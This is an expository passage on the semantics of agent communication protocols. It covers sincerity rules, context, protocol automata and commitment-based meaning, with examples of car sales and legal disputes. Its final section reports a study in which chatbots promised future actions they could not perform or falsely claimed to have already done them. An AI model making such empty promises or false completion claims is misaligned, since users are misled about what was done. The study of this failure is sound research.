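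The partner's commitments can also make a claim legal. Suppose Avi believes only "if *p* then *q*", and Bob has claimed *p*. Avi can take *p* from Bob's commitment store and build an argument for *q*, so he may claim *q* even though *p* is not in his own belief base, Σ_Avi. The legality of his claim then depends on the dialogue history as well as on Σ_Avi.

### Single rules and whole protocols

Parsons and colleagues use these attitudes in several protocols. In the simplest, one agent seeks information from another. Suppose Bob has no argument for or against *q* and asks Avi whether the car is safe.

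| Move | Condition | Belief base it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Bob asks whether *q* | none | neither |
| Avi claims *q* or not-*q*, or says that he cannot answer | his assertion attitude must allow the claim; he may decline to answer only if it allows neither | Σ_Avi |
| Bob accepts the claim or challenges it | he must accept if his acceptance attitude allows, and otherwise challenge | Σ_Bob |
| Avi states his premises | he must have an argument for the claim | Σ_Avi |

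Bob then accepts or challenges each premise in turn. The legality of each move depends on at most one belief base, that of the agent making it. Claims depend on the speaker's beliefs and acceptances on those of the agent that heard the claim, so the protocol as a whole depends on the beliefs of both agents.

Some of this dependence is in the protocol's rules rather than in the definitions of the locutions. For example, the definition of a challenge contains no condition on beliefs, but the protocol allows Bob to challenge a claim only if he can't accept it. His legal replies to a claim may therefore depend on what he believes.

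Some rules depend on both agents' belief bases. In an inquiry, two agents look for an answer that neither has yet. Parsons and colleagues stipulate that neither agent has an argument for or against the statement in question at the start. The inquiry succeeds when the two commitment stores together provide an argument for the statement that both agents' attitudes allow them to accept. Neither agent can check these conditions alone, because each would need to know what the other believes.

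In *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge add a final step to the inquiry, in which one agent and then the other accepts the statement. This lets each agent announce the result of a test that only it can perform.

Researchers disagree about whether the attitudes belong to the protocol. Parsons and colleagues treat them as part of the agent's own decision-making. They also claim that their dialogues have a social semantics, because an agent that makes a claim must back it up with an argument. Bodenstaff, Prakken and Vreeswijk, in *On Formalising Dialogue Systems for Argumentation in Event Calculus*, instead read the protocol rules as referring to the players' internal states, in line with Prakken's classification.

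Each side is right about a different part of the system. The duty to supply an argument is public, since Bob can see whether Avi has supplied one, but permission to make the claim is private.

Letting agents choose their own attitudes would not make this permission public, because under all three assertion attitudes Avi may claim *q* only if he has an argument for it. To get a public semantics, the designers would have to treat the attitudes as strategic advice that an agent is free to ignore. Bob could then no longer count on Avi having an argument when Bob challenges him.

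### What a partner learns from a sincere move

If Bob assumes that Avi obeys a rule about beliefs, he can learn about Avi's beliefs from Avi's moves. He lists the belief bases that Avi might have and crosses out those that would have made any of Avi's moves illegal.

Suppose Bob knows that Avi has no relevant beliefs except possibly *p* and "if *p* then *q*". There are four possible belief bases, and none contains a conflict, so the three assertion attitudes allow the same claims. Bob asks about *q* and, if Avi cannot answer, starts another dialogue about *p*.

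| Avi's answers | Belief bases that remain possible |
|---|---|
| *q* | {*p*, if *p* then *q*} |
| Cannot answer about *q*, then claims *p* | {*p*} |
| Cannot answer about *q* or *p* | ∅ or {if *p* then *q*} |

A single claim can thus reveal Avi's entire belief base. Even his failure to answer is informative, because the protocol lets him decline only if he can't make either claim. If Avi doesn't have to be sincere, all four belief bases remain possible whatever he says.

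A failure to answer is less informative under FIPA's rules. An agent may refuse to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer, or because it doesn't want the asker to know what it believes. If Bob asks Avi a question and Avi refuses without giving a clear reason, Bob can't tell which reason applies.

How much Bob learns also depends on Avi's attitude. In the faulty airbag example, suppose Bob knows all of Avi's beliefs but not whether Avi has the mechanic's result. If Avi doesn't have it, he doesn't believe not-*f*. Bob asks whether the car is safe.

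| Avi's assertion attitude | Possible claims with the mechanic's result | Possible claims without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | *q* or not-*q* | *q* or not-*q* |
| Careful | not-*q* | not-*q* |
| Thoughtful | *q* | not-*q* |

If Avi is thoughtful, Bob can tell from his answer whether the inspection took place. Bob learns nothing about the inspection from a careful Avi, who says that the car is unsafe whether or not it took place, or from a confident one. To draw the right conclusion, Bob therefore needs to know Avi's attitude and trust him to follow the rules.

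Bob also cannot always conclude that Avi would accept the same claim from someone else. Parsons and colleagues call an agent *reliable* if it can assert only what it would itself accept. An agent that is careful about asserting but skeptical about accepting is not reliable, because with all four beliefs from the original example, it may claim that the car is unsafe but would reject that claim from Bob. An agent that is thoughtful about asserting but cautious about accepting is also unreliable, since it may claim that the car is safe but would not accept this from Bob. The only reliable combinations are careful with cautious, thoughtful with skeptical, and any assertion attitude with credulous.

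In FIPA ACL, the receiver of an inform is entitled to believe that the sender believes the statement and wants the receiver to believe it. If the sender has obeyed the precondition, the receiver can also infer something about what the sender thinks the receiver believes. When Avi informs Bob that *p*, Bob can conclude that Avi did not think Bob had a view on *p*. If Avi had sent a confirm instead, Bob could conclude that Avi thought Bob was leaning towards *p* but unsure.

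The logic behind the language affects which further beliefs the receiver can attribute to the sender. Suppose that Avi tells Bob *p* and later "if *p* then *q*", without changing his mind in between. In FIPA's logic an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so Bob may conclude that Avi believes *q*. Labrou and Finin deliberately prevent this inference in their semantics for KQML, under which Avi may believe both statements without believing *q*. They point out that Avi might be a simple program that draws no inferences, or that he might not want others to hold him responsible for inferences he makes privately.

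If Avi asks a broker to inform Bob that *q*, FIPA's standard rule requires the broker to believe *q* before passing the message on. FIPA also describes a weaker version in which the broker tells Bob only that Avi intends him to be informed of *q*. In KQML, the broker puts another agent's answer inside a separate *forward* message. Labrou and Finin explain that the receiver should not conclude that the broker believes the answer. The receiver learns that some agent believes it, but not which one.

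### Why designers include such rules

FIPA's preconditions and rational effects are meant to help agents plan. In FIPA's example, Harry wants to have a barbecue and needs to know whether it is raining. Asking Sally about the weather could give him that information, but asking whether she has bought shares in Acme could not. In general, if an agent intends a result and knows of messages with that result as their rational effect, it will intend to send one of them, unless it wants that kind of message to be impossible. It then uses the preconditions to determine which of these messages it is in a position to send. Harry still can't be certain of an answer, because Sally may be busy.

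This is a good reason to write down what each message is for, but a weaker reason to make the preconditions binding, since Harry could follow them as part of his strategy. Other agents can also rely on a binding rule, provided they have reason to think Harry will obey it.

Designers also want to exclude pointless messages. FIPA argues that an agent can't rationally intend to bring about something it believes is already the case, so it should not tell another agent what it thinks that agent already knows. KQML's *tell* also excludes anything the receiver hasn't asked for.

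Sincerity rules make the most sense when agents want to help each other. Parsons and colleagues write that information-seeking dialogues assume the agents are reasonably benevolent. An unhelpful Avi could decline to answer, and he might be able to mislead Bob. Benevolence is more plausible between programs working on a shared task than between a buyer and seller with different owners. When the agents are benevolent, the rules let Bob challenge any claim and expect an argument in reply, so the dialogue does not get stuck at that point.

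Labrou and Finin argue that describing an agent's state before it sends a message and after it receives one helps programmers write the code that processes messages. They also wanted programmers to be free to build different kinds of agents, and objected to languages whose semantics depended on a detailed theory of how agents reason. FIPA tries to leave programmers free in another way. It allows goals and intentions to exist only implicitly in the way a simple program works, and its account of them is not a design for an agent.

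An agent may still need a lot of computation to find out whether a move is legal. Parsons and colleagues prove that, in ordinary propositional logic, deciding whether a belief base contains an argument for a given statement is extremely hard in the worst case. Even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem in a single step, this problem would be as hard as NP-complete problems are for an ordinary computer. Deciding whether an argument is acceptable is harder still. Parsons and colleagues suggest a more restricted language, such as one limited to simple if-then rules, in which agents can construct proofs efficiently.

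They also defend the confident attitude as a response to limited resources. An agent can claim what seems reasonable and look into the matter more closely only if another agent objects. This saves the agent only the work of comparing its argument with others, because even a confident agent must have an argument for what it claims.

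## What context is and when a protocol depends on it

Whether a move is legal can also depend on facts outside the agents' minds, and researchers call several kinds of such facts "context". Suppose Avi wants to tell Bob that the car costs $4,000. Whether he may do so could depend on a law that limits what dealers can charge. The law is context in the formal sense and belongs to K, the knowledge fixed before the dialogue that no participant may dispute. The move's legality could also depend on what the two have already said, which is the dialogue history, d, or on their social setting, such as whether they are rivals in a negotiation or colleagues at the same firm. The social setting determines how much honesty or help each can expect from the other.

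Only K matters for context-independence. A protocol can have that property and still depend on the whole history or suit only one social setting.

### Statutes as context

Prakken's typical examples of a context are the relevant laws in a legal dispute and the description of the faulty system in a diagnostic dialogue. Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, works through a contract dispute in which a single rule of procedure decides the case. The plaintiff claims 500 euros for goods he delivered under a signed contract. The defendant replies that he was insane when he agreed to it, and produces a court document as proof. The plaintiff then offers a lab report showing that the document is a forgery. But the judge received the report after the written phase, so it is inadmissible, and the plaintiff loses.

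A simplified version of this dispute shows what K can do. Assume that the defendant admits signing the contract and not paying, and that the contract binds him unless a statute releases him. K contains two statutes:

- *The insanity statute*: a contract does not bind a person who was insane when he signed it.
- *The deadline statute*: evidence that arrives after the written phase is inadmissible.

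Under this protocol, a party may not present evidence that K makes inadmissible. The defendant wins if K and the evidence presented release him from the contract, and otherwise the plaintiff wins. The written phase is over, the defendant has produced his court document, and the plaintiff now has the lab report.

| Statutes in K | May the plaintiff present the report? | Winner if the dialogue ends without the report | Winner if he presents the report |
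|---|---|---|---|
| Both | no | defendant | not possible |
| Insanity statute only | yes | defendant | plaintiff |
| Deadline statute only | no | plaintiff | not possible |
| None | yes | plaintiff | plaintiff |

Comparing the top row with the bottom one shows that this protocol is not context-independent, because both the legal moves and the outcome depend on the context K. After the same history, the plaintiff may present the report if K is empty but not if K contains both statutes. If he says nothing more, he wins when K is empty and loses when it contains both statutes, even though the two dialogues contain the same moves.

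The deadline statute changes which moves are allowed, and the insanity statute changes who wins after a given history. The deadline statute can also affect the outcome indirectly, because under the insanity statute alone the plaintiff could have won by presenting the report.

### Where the law enters Prakken's model

In Prakken's own model, which has three players, the law takes effect through the judge. In the first phase, the plaintiff and defendant argue their case, and the judge may rule a move illegal or decide which side must produce evidence for a disputed statement. In the second, only the judge speaks.

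Presenting the lab report is a legal move in this dialogue game, but the judge rules that the move violates the rules of legal procedure, and after that nobody may reply to it. The plaintiff's remaining argument is that he could not have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal. The judge rejects this because the plaintiff could have checked the court's register. Prakken shows that the plaintiff would have a winning strategy if everything said in the dialogue counted, but that the defendant has one once the report's premises are excluded.

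Prakken distinguishes the protocol's rules, which he considers rational for any adjudication, from the rules of a particular legal procedure, which the judge checks. No protocol rule obliges the judge to exclude late evidence. The judge could admit it despite the deadline statute, or exclude it even if the statute did not exist. The statute therefore guides his choice among the moves the protocol allows, as a strategy would. His ruling becomes part of the history, so an observer can work out its effect without knowing the statute, but needs the statute to tell whether the ruling was correct. The protocol itself would depend on the statute only if a designer added a rule requiring the judge to apply it.

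The assignment of the burden of persuasion, another input to the model, is more like a context. This burden determines which side loses an issue when the evidence is equally strong on both sides. In the example, the plaintiff argues that the signature is genuine because it looks like three known signatures of the defendant, and the defendant replies that it does not look like a fourth. If the plaintiff has the burden, he may not answer by repeating his argument, and he needs the judge to rule that it is stronger. If the defendant has the burden of showing that something is wrong with the signature, the plaintiff may repeat his argument, and the judge does not need to compare the two. The assignment thus affects which moves are legal. It still isn't quite a context in Prakken's sense, because it can change between stages of the dialogue, whereas K must stay the same.

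### Why a designer might want a context

A context can stop a dialogue from going on forever. If Avi claims *p*, Bob can ask why. If Avi gives *q* as his reason, Bob can ask why *q*, and so on for as long as Avi has reasons to give. Prakken observes that researchers can generally prove termination only if arguments have to take their premises from the context or from the participants' belief bases.

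If the premises must come from the speaker's beliefs, the protocol loses its public semantics. If they must come from K, the protocol becomes context-dependent, but anyone who can read K can check whether a premise is allowed. The second solution seems better for agents with different owners, provided the owners can agree on K beforehand.

Prakken also mentions a solution that requires neither, which is to let a third party reverse the burden of proof. Bob would then have to argue for not-*q* instead of just asking why *q*. The judge in the adjudication model has this power. When the plaintiff in the contract dispute questions the court document, the judge uses it because the document looks official.

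### How much history a protocol needs

Protocols differ in how much of the dialogue history they need. In *Abstract Models for Dialogue Protocols*, Fernández and Endriss classify them by the kind of abstract machine that can distinguish legal dialogues from illegal ones.

They start with the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, in which each message leads from one state to another. One of their examples is a protocol for keeping another agent up to date. At the start, the only legal move is for agent A to inform agent B of something. B may then acknowledge the message or end the dialogue. If B acknowledges it, A may send another update or end the dialogue. A may never send two updates in a row. The machine does not store the messages, so its current state alone determines which messages are legal next.

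This is not enough for questions inside questions. In one of Fernández and Endriss's examples, a customer asks for a bottle of beer and the seller asks whether he is twenty-one. The customer says no, so the seller says no too. They answer the second question first, and in principle they could ask any number of further questions before answering any of them.

An automaton with ten states cannot enforce a protocol that requires one answer for every question. Of the eleven dialogues that begin with zero to ten questions, at least two must leave the automaton in the same state, perhaps the ones with three and seven questions. It treats those two identically from then on. If it lets the first end after three answers, it must also let the second end after three, with four questions still open. A larger automaton has the same problem with longer dialogues.

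The solution is to add a memory called a stack. The machine puts each new question on top of the stack and removes the top one when its answer arrives. The dialogue may end when the stack is empty.

Other kinds of memory give the following hierarchy:

| What the machine has | What it can handle | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The previous message only | after a proposal, the other agent must accept, reject or make a counterproposal | less than a finite automaton |
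| A finite automaton | a system may ask its user to repeat something at most three times | the starting point |
| An automaton and a set | an agent may retract only what is in its commitment store | same as a finite automaton |
| An automaton and a stack | questions inside questions | more than a finite automaton |
| An automaton and a stack of sets | as above, but an agent may answer some questions in any order | same as with a stack |
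| An automaton and a list | any rule that refers to the full history and the order of its messages | same as a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer |

A commitment store adds no power to an automaton. If there are 20 statements that an agent could be committed to, its store can have only 2^20 different contents, or about a million. A larger automaton could have a separate state for each combination of the store's contents and one of the original states. That automaton would be impractical to write down, so the store is still useful. This argument works only if the number of statements is finite, or if the protocol treats them as a finite number of kinds.

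The advantage of a stack also disappears if there is a limit on how many questions can be open at once. Fernández and Endriss think such a limit is reasonable in practice, even for software agents.

None of these machines takes K as a separate input, but a designer who knows K can build it into the machine. In the contract dispute, the automaton for the deadline statute would have no transition for presenting the late report, while the automaton for an empty context would have one. The protocol is context-dependent because different contexts require different automata. Remembering more of the dialogue would not remove this dependence, because the moves up to that point would be the same in both contexts.

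### Assertions for different social settings

In the late 1990s, critics of KQML and of Arcol, the language on which FIPA ACL is largely based, complained that both had a fixed context, by which they meant the social setting. Arcol's designers developed it for a user interface, where a program deals with a single user and it makes sense to require the program to be sincere and helpful. These requirements are much less suitable for a negotiation between programs that work for different people.

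For example, suppose Avi and Bob have haggled over a spare key and agreed on a price. Avi says, "Okay, so the price is $5." He knows Bob already believes this, but he wants to close the negotiation formally. He cannot do so in Arcol, where an agent may tell another agent only what it thinks the other does not already believe. He cannot use FIPA's *inform* either, because he believes Bob has a view about the price, or KQML's *tell*, because Bob has not asked for the information. In all three languages, the sentence counts as a way to pass on information, but Avi is using it to close a deal.

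Languages also differ in what they require of an ordinary assertion. In *Negotiating the Semantics of Agent Communication Languages*, Reed, Norman and Jennings (2002) compare FIPA's *inform* and KQML's *tell* with INF, the equivalent message in an agent system called KAoS. They translate all three definitions into FIPA's logic to make them comparable.

| Message | Must the speaker believe the statement? | Result if the message succeeds |
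|---|---|---|
| FIPA's *inform* | yes | the hearer believes the statement |
| KAoS's INF | no | a belief that speaker and hearer both hold the statement true, and that each knows the other does |
| KQML's *tell* | yes | the hearer believes that the speaker believes the statement, and the speaker knows this |

Under the KAoS definition, the speaker aims for both agents to accept the statement but will settle for a shared belief that the speaker accepts it. Sincerity isn't a condition for sending the message, though it may follow from the agents' states of mind in particular circumstances.

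Reed and colleagues argue that none of these definitions is the correct one. Partners with a close and reliable relationship can save effort by assuming that one message is enough to establish a shared belief. Agents that have just met should probably draw weaker conclusions, as KQML's definition does. Reed and colleagues therefore propose that agents vote on the meanings of their messages when they meet. They point out that under a fixed standard, an agent cannot check which definition its partner is using and must assume that the partner conforms.

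### Flexible settings and context-independent rules

People who want context to be flexible can still accept context-independence. They want to choose different rules for different settings, whereas context-independence is about whether K matters once the rules are in place. For example, colleagues could adopt a protocol with a sincerity condition and traders could adopt one without it, and both protocols could be context-independent.

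FIPA's *inform* shows that the two issues are separate. Whether an agent may send it is context-independent in Prakken's sense, because its preconditions refer to the agents' attitudes and not to any K. The complaint about a fixed context still applies, because those preconditions are the same in every social setting.

Context-independence remains valuable when agents can choose their rules. The agents do not have to agree on any background knowledge before they start, and an observer can determine which moves were legal without such knowledge. This particularly helps firms that have not dealt with each other before.

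A conflict arises only if a designer puts the social setting into K. For example, a single protocol is context-dependent by definition if it forbids agents to claim what they don't believe except when K contains "this is a negotiation". The designer could instead publish two protocols and have the agents name one in their opening messages. An observer would still need to know which protocol applied, but could find this out from the history.

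### A context that only one party can read

The context K is supposed to be consistent and fixed, and the participants must respect it, but Prakken's definition does not require that they can all read it. For example, the seller in an auction may set a secret reserve price of $4,000 that only the auctioneer can see. The price still belongs to K, because every bidder accepts in advance that no lower bid can win and nobody can change the price once bidding starts. If the highest bid is $3,800, it loses, whereas it would have won if K were empty.

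The auction can still have a public semantics, because the legal bids do not depend on anyone's beliefs. But the bidders cannot check the result. So even with a public semantics, an observer who has every message of a context-dependent protocol still needs K to determine the outcome. The auctioneer could help by depositing the price in a sealed envelope and opening it after the sale.

Now suppose Avi's owner privately tells him not to sell the car for less than $4,000. The figure is the same and just as secret, but it belongs to Avi's private state. Bob has not agreed to be bound by it, and Avi's owner can lower it during the negotiation. If Avi sells for $3,800, he disobeys his owner but does not break the protocol. A designer could add a rule that Avi may not sell below his private minimum, but the legal moves would then depend on Avi's private state and not on Bob's.

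Developers usually give an agent built on a language model a system prompt, which is a text that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the other party normally can't read. Engineers use "context" for all of the model's input, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. This usage combines things that the formal definitions separate, so a text can be in a model's context without being in K.

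Suppose Avi is such an agent. Most of his system prompt will normally belong to his private state. The prompt may be fixed before the dialogue, but a private belief base may be too. Bob has not accepted the prompt as common ground, and it may contain contradictory instructions, which K may not contain. An instruction such as "don't go below $4,000" is best seen as part of Avi's strategy. Fernández and Endriss make the same distinction when they describe a protocol as common to all participants and a strategy as private.

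But a prompt can contain several kinds of material. If Avi and Bob trade on an online marketplace, both owners might agree to treat the manufacturer's specification of the car as correct, and the marketplace's operator might then insert it into both agents' prompts. The specification then belongs to K, even though each agent reads it in a private prompt. The operator might also insert the instruction "answer every offer by accepting it, rejecting it or making a counteroffer". This is a copy of one of the protocol's rules, so it belongs to neither K nor Avi's private state.

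One can classify a passage by imagining that it changes only in Avi's prompt and asking whether his legal moves change. If the minimum price drops to $3,500, Avi will probably make different offers, but the protocol allows the same ones as before. The passage affects only his strategy, and the semantics can still be public. If the marketplace required every agent to obey its own system prompt, the same change would make some previously forbidden offers legal. The protocol would then have a private semantics, and Bob could not tell from the messages whether Avi was obeying the rule.

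## Meaning defined by public commitments

Bob can't see whether Avi is following his private instructions, but he can hold Avi to what he says. Singh notes in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not he meant to, and that someone who clicks "submit" on a shopping site has authorised a charge to his credit card, whatever he believed or intended. A shared rule determines what each act counts as. A protocol can define its messages in the same way, for instance by stipulating that an offer commits the sender to trade on the stated terms. Bob then needs only the message and the rule to know what Avi's offer means.

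### The life of a commitment

Hamblin's commitment stores contain statements that a speaker must maintain. Protocols for trade also need commitments to act, which Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, write with four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

The debtor owes the creditor the content once the condition holds. Let *paid* be "Bob has paid Avi $4,000" and *delivered* be "Avi has delivered the car". If Avi offers Bob the car for $4,000, he creates C(Avi, Bob, *paid*, *delivered*). Several things can then happen to this commitment:

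- *Detachment*: Bob pays, so the condition holds. This leaves C(Avi, Bob, ⊤, *delivered*), where ⊤ means that no condition remains. Avi now owes Bob the car.
- *Discharge*: Avi delivers the car. He can do this before Bob pays, in which case the commitment ends without ever becoming detached.
- *Expiry*: Bob never pays and Avi never delivers. The commitment lapses and nobody has broken it.
- *Violation*: Bob pays but Avi never delivers.
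- *Release*: Bob, the creditor, frees Avi from the commitment, for example by rejecting the offer.
- *Cancellation*: Avi, the debtor, withdraws. Other commitments may restrict his right to do so or make him pay for it.

The word "never" causes a practical problem, because at any moment Bob might still pay later. Deadlines solve this problem. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a sale in which the buyer's payment must arrive within five seconds of the offer. If the payment is late or too small, the seller's commitment expires. Otherwise, the seller has five seconds to ship the goods and violates the commitment by missing that deadline.

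In the same example, the offer creates a second commitment that applies if the seller violates the first. If the seller fails to ship, it has two seconds to refund at least what the buyer paid. Chopra and Singh call this pattern compensation. In their own example, the merchant owes the customer a discount on the next purchase.

### From a price quote to payment

Suppose that Avi quotes Bob a price of $4,000, and that their protocol treats a quote as an offer rather than as information about the market. Chopra and Singh define the messages that such a sale needs. An offer creates the seller's commitment, and an acceptance creates a matching commitment for the buyer. Messages of delivery and payment establish that these things have happened. The commitment stores then change as follows:

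| Message | Avi's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | empty | empty |
| Avi offers the car for $4,000 | C(Avi, Bob, *paid*, *delivered*) | empty |
| Bob accepts | C(Avi, Bob, *paid*, *delivered*) | C(Bob, Avi, *delivered*, *paid*) |
| Avi delivers the car | empty | C(Bob, Avi, ⊤, *paid*) |
| Bob pays | empty | empty |

The delivery has two effects. It discharges Avi's commitment, and it detaches Bob's, so Bob now owes the money unconditionally.

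Bob could also pay first, which would discharge his commitment and detach Avi's. Both stores would again be empty once Avi delivered. Bob could skip the acceptance and pay as soon as he received the offer. If he rejected the offer instead, he would release Avi and leave both stores empty.

A counteroffer reverses the roles of debtor and creditor. If Bob wants winter tyres included, he can commit to paying $4,000 if Avi delivers both the car and the tyres. If he asks for nothing extra, his counteroffer creates the same commitment as an acceptance.

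This flexibility is a main attraction of commitments. A finite automaton, like those in the previous section, can specify which message may follow which, but its designer must choose the routes in advance. Singh objects that it also leaves the messages as arbitrary tokens. With commitments, an agent can take a shortcut or deal with an interruption, and the others can still work out who owes what. In the *Azorus* sale, a buyer, a seller and a bank use only six types of message, but the sale can be completed in 658 different ways.

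However, the stores are only as reliable as the messages that change them. In Chopra and Singh's protocol, the seller's own message establishes delivery. If Avi sends that message and keeps the car, the stores will show that Bob owes him $4,000. A designer could require Bob or a delivery firm to confirm delivery. *Azorus* similarly has the bank report payment to the seller.

### Singh's three claims

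Offers and payments suit this treatment well because they concern actions. Singh's social semantics (1999–2000) extends it to other messages, including ordinary assertions. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker implicitly claims that each utterance is true, that it is sincere and that the speaker is justified in making it. Singh calls these the objective, subjective and practical claims, and turns each into a commitment.

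Suppose Avi informs Bob that the car has an airbag (*p*). In Singh's notation, which has no separate place for a condition, Avi takes on three commitments:

- Objective: C(Avi, Bob, *p*)
- Subjective: C(Avi, Bob, B_Avi *p*), where B_Avi *p* means that Avi believes *p*
- Practical: C(Avi, G, inform(Avi, Bob, *p*) ⇝ *p*)

G is the group within which the agents communicate, such as a marketplace. Singh calls G the context, but it differs from K because G is itself a kind of agent that can be a party to commitments. The arrow ⇝ means roughly that whenever Avi sends this message, *p* is true in all similar situations. So Avi vouches to the group that his message is a reliable sign that *p* is true.

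If Avi is only guessing that the car has an airbag, and it does have one, his objective claim is still true. But he would presumably have said the same about a similar car without one, so he has arguably broken his practical commitment. We can conclude this without knowing his beliefs, though we do have to judge which situations count as similar.

The claims for other types of message follow the same pattern:

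| Avi's message to Bob | Objective claim | Subjective claim | Practical claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| promise *p* | *p* will come about | Avi intends *p* to come about | Avi can make *p* happen |
| permit *p* | *p* may come about | Avi does not intend to prevent *p* | Avi has the authority to free Bob from any commitment to prevent *p* |
| declare *p* | *p* is true | Avi intends to bring *p* about | Avi makes *p* true by saying so |

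Requests are harder to fit in. Singh's table gives the objective claim of a request as a commitment by the receiver to do what the sender asks. Taken literally, this would let Bob commit Avi to an action just by asking for it. Singh explains that this commitment is only what the sender expects and is not part of the objective meaning. The sender's practical claim is that the receiver has already agreed to accept such requests.

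Chopra and Singh later list "commit another as debtor" among the mistakes a designer should avoid. In their example, a bookseller, EBook, makes an offer that binds a different company, BookWorld. The offer is legitimate only if BookWorld has already committed to accepting such instructions from EBook.

### A public commitment to be sincere

The subjective claim seems to reintroduce Avi's private state, because it commits him to believing what he says. Singh replies that a claim made in conversation is public even when it is about something private. By speaking, Avi has committed himself to being sincere, and Bob can challenge him on it.

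Singh is right that the commitment exists, but whether Avi keeps it still depends on his belief base, Σ_Avi. If Avi doesn't believe *p*, he breaks FIPA's rule for *inform* by sending the message. Under Singh's semantics, his message is a valid *inform* and creates the same three commitments as anyone else's, but he violates the subjective one from the start. His beliefs don't affect which moves are legal for him or what the commitment stores contain, so the semantics remains public in Prakken's sense.

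The subjective commitment is harder to check. Singh suggests that Bob might catch Avi contradicting himself, or infer Avi's beliefs from what he does later. But Singh accepts that this is unreliable without strong assumptions about how Avi works, and concludes that "the subjective meaning cannot be used in open environments". He intends designers to build and check protocols using only the objective and practical claims.

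This answer is sensible, but it means that part of his semantics has no use in the systems he cares about most. The subjective claim also becomes a problem if a designer attaches consequences to it. Suppose a protocol bars an agent from making further offers once it has violated any commitment. An insincere statement would then change which moves are legal, so the legal moves would depend on Σ_Avi and the protocol would no longer have a public semantics. The designer can avoid this by leaving out the subjective commitments.

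### A protocol as a map from locutions to commitments

Johnson and colleagues leave beliefs out of their approach. They model a protocol as a map from what agents say to what they are committed to, and they require the map to preserve structure. This means that translating a whole dialogue into commitments must give the same result as translating each part and then combining the commitments. Similarly, ringing up two baskets separately at a supermarket till and adding the totals gives the same result as ringing them up together.

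The mathematics comes from category theory, which studies arrows and how they combine. The model has three parts:

- D, a category whose arrows are locutions and sequences of locutions. The points that the arrows connect are placeholders that mark where an utterance begins and ends.
- O, a category whose arrows are commitments.
- F, a map from D to O, which mathematicians call a functor.

If *f* and *g* are locutions, *gf* means *f* followed by *g*, so one reads from right to left. The requirement to preserve structure is then:

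F(*gf*) = F(*g*)F(*f*)

If the protocol does not allow *g* after *f*, then *gf* = ∗, where ∗ is a special arrow for anything illegal. Combining ∗ with another arrow always gives ∗, so a dialogue that has broken the rules cannot become legal again. F maps ∗ in D to ∗ in O.

Their English auction has two bidders, *a* and *b*. Each can raise the current bid by some amount, and a clock ticks when nobody bids. Three ticks in a row end the auction. Each outcome is a pair consisting of the last bidder and an amount, so F translates "*a* raises the bid by *n*" into (*a*, *n*). If *b* then raises it by *m*, the outcomes combine as follows:

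(*b*, *m*)(*a*, *n*) = (*b*, *m* + *n*)

The amounts add up, and the later bidder replaces the earlier one. Suppose the bidding starts at zero, *a* raises it by $100, *b* raises it by $50 and the clock ticks three times. A tick changes nothing, so the result is (*b*, 150), and *b* must buy the item for $150 if the seller agrees. If *b* had bid first and *a* second, with the same increases, the result would have been (*a*, 150), so the order of the bids affects who has to pay but not the price.

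The choice of O also determines what an agent can take back. An agent can freely retract a commitment if O contains an inverse that cancels it. The auction has no negative amounts, so no later bid can lower the price. O also discards information that a seller might want. If *b* fails to pay, the seller can't tell from (*b*, 150) that *a* was willing to pay $100.

Nothing in the model corresponds to a belief base. F takes a dialogue and returns a commitment, so two agents that say the same things at the same points end up with the same commitments. If a claim committed only a speaker who believed it, F would have to give two different results for the same dialogue, which no function can do. A designer could avoid this by using one arrow for a sincere claim and another for an insincere one, or by labelling the placeholders with the agents' beliefs. But then an observer could not tell from the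 messages which arrow an agent had used.

The model also has no separate place for background knowledge, but it helps show what such knowledge affects. In the contract dispute from the previous section, the deadline statute would change D, since it restricts the legal moves, whereas the insanity statute might change only F. *Modelling Multi-Agent Interaction Protocols Using Categories Enriched over Pointed Sets*, by Johnson, Miller and McBurney, presents a fuller version of the theory and gives this separation as a reason for the design. This separation allows protocols with the same legal dialogues to have different outcomes.

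FIPA ACL has no rules about order, so in this model D contains every possible sequence of locutions and none is illegal. FIPA also associates no commitments with locutions, so O has a single legal arrow, which stands for no change, and F sends every dialogue to it. A conversation in which Avi agrees to sell the car therefore has the same outcome as one in which he refuses. All the detail in FIPA's definitions concerns what the agents believe and intend, which the model cannot represent.

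This result only shows what the model leaves out, but it is still informative because the model keeps everything a protocol makes public about what its messages commit agents to, and FIPA makes none of this public. A designer could fix this fairly easily by keeping FIPA's message types and replacing O with something richer, such as Singh's objective and practical commitments.

### Motives, enforcement and records

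Commitments do not explain why an agent sends a message. FIPA's rational effects give an agent a reason to choose one message over another, whereas C(Avi, Bob, *paid*, *delivered*) only describes what Avi will owe if he makes the offer. Commitments also do not determine who should act first. *Azorus* describes a buyer who waits for the goods before paying and a seller who waits for payment before shipping. Neither owes the other anything yet, so both commitments expire without being violated and the sale never happens.

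The designer can change the commitments so that Bob's acceptance, rather than his payment, obliges Avi to deliver. Avi would then violate his commitment if he kept waiting after Bob had accepted. The two could still deadlock, since Bob might refuse to accept until he has the car. Advocates of commitments can reasonably reply that agents with different owners will have different motives, and that a protocol shouldn't prescribe them, but somebody else then has to supply those motives.

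An agent may also make a commitment that it cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that make promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they will not run again until the user writes to them. They gave language models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. In one condition, where the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible or claimed to have already done it in 45.9% of their responses. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%.

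Even with the right tool, every model sometimes promised a later action without making the tool call that would have arranged it. When the researchers told the open-weight models when they would run and what they could remember, failures fell by nearly half in the settings where the request was impossible, but not where a scheduling tool was available.

These rates probably don't reflect ordinary use. Tang and colleagues wrote about half of the requests themselves, after searching public chat logs and finding none they could use. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, and human checks showed that the procedure tended to overcount failures. But the experiment shows that a well-formed promise can create a commitment that the agent cannot keep. In Singh's terms, the practical claim of such a promise is false. A developer can establish this by checking the agent's tools,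 without having to know what the model believes.

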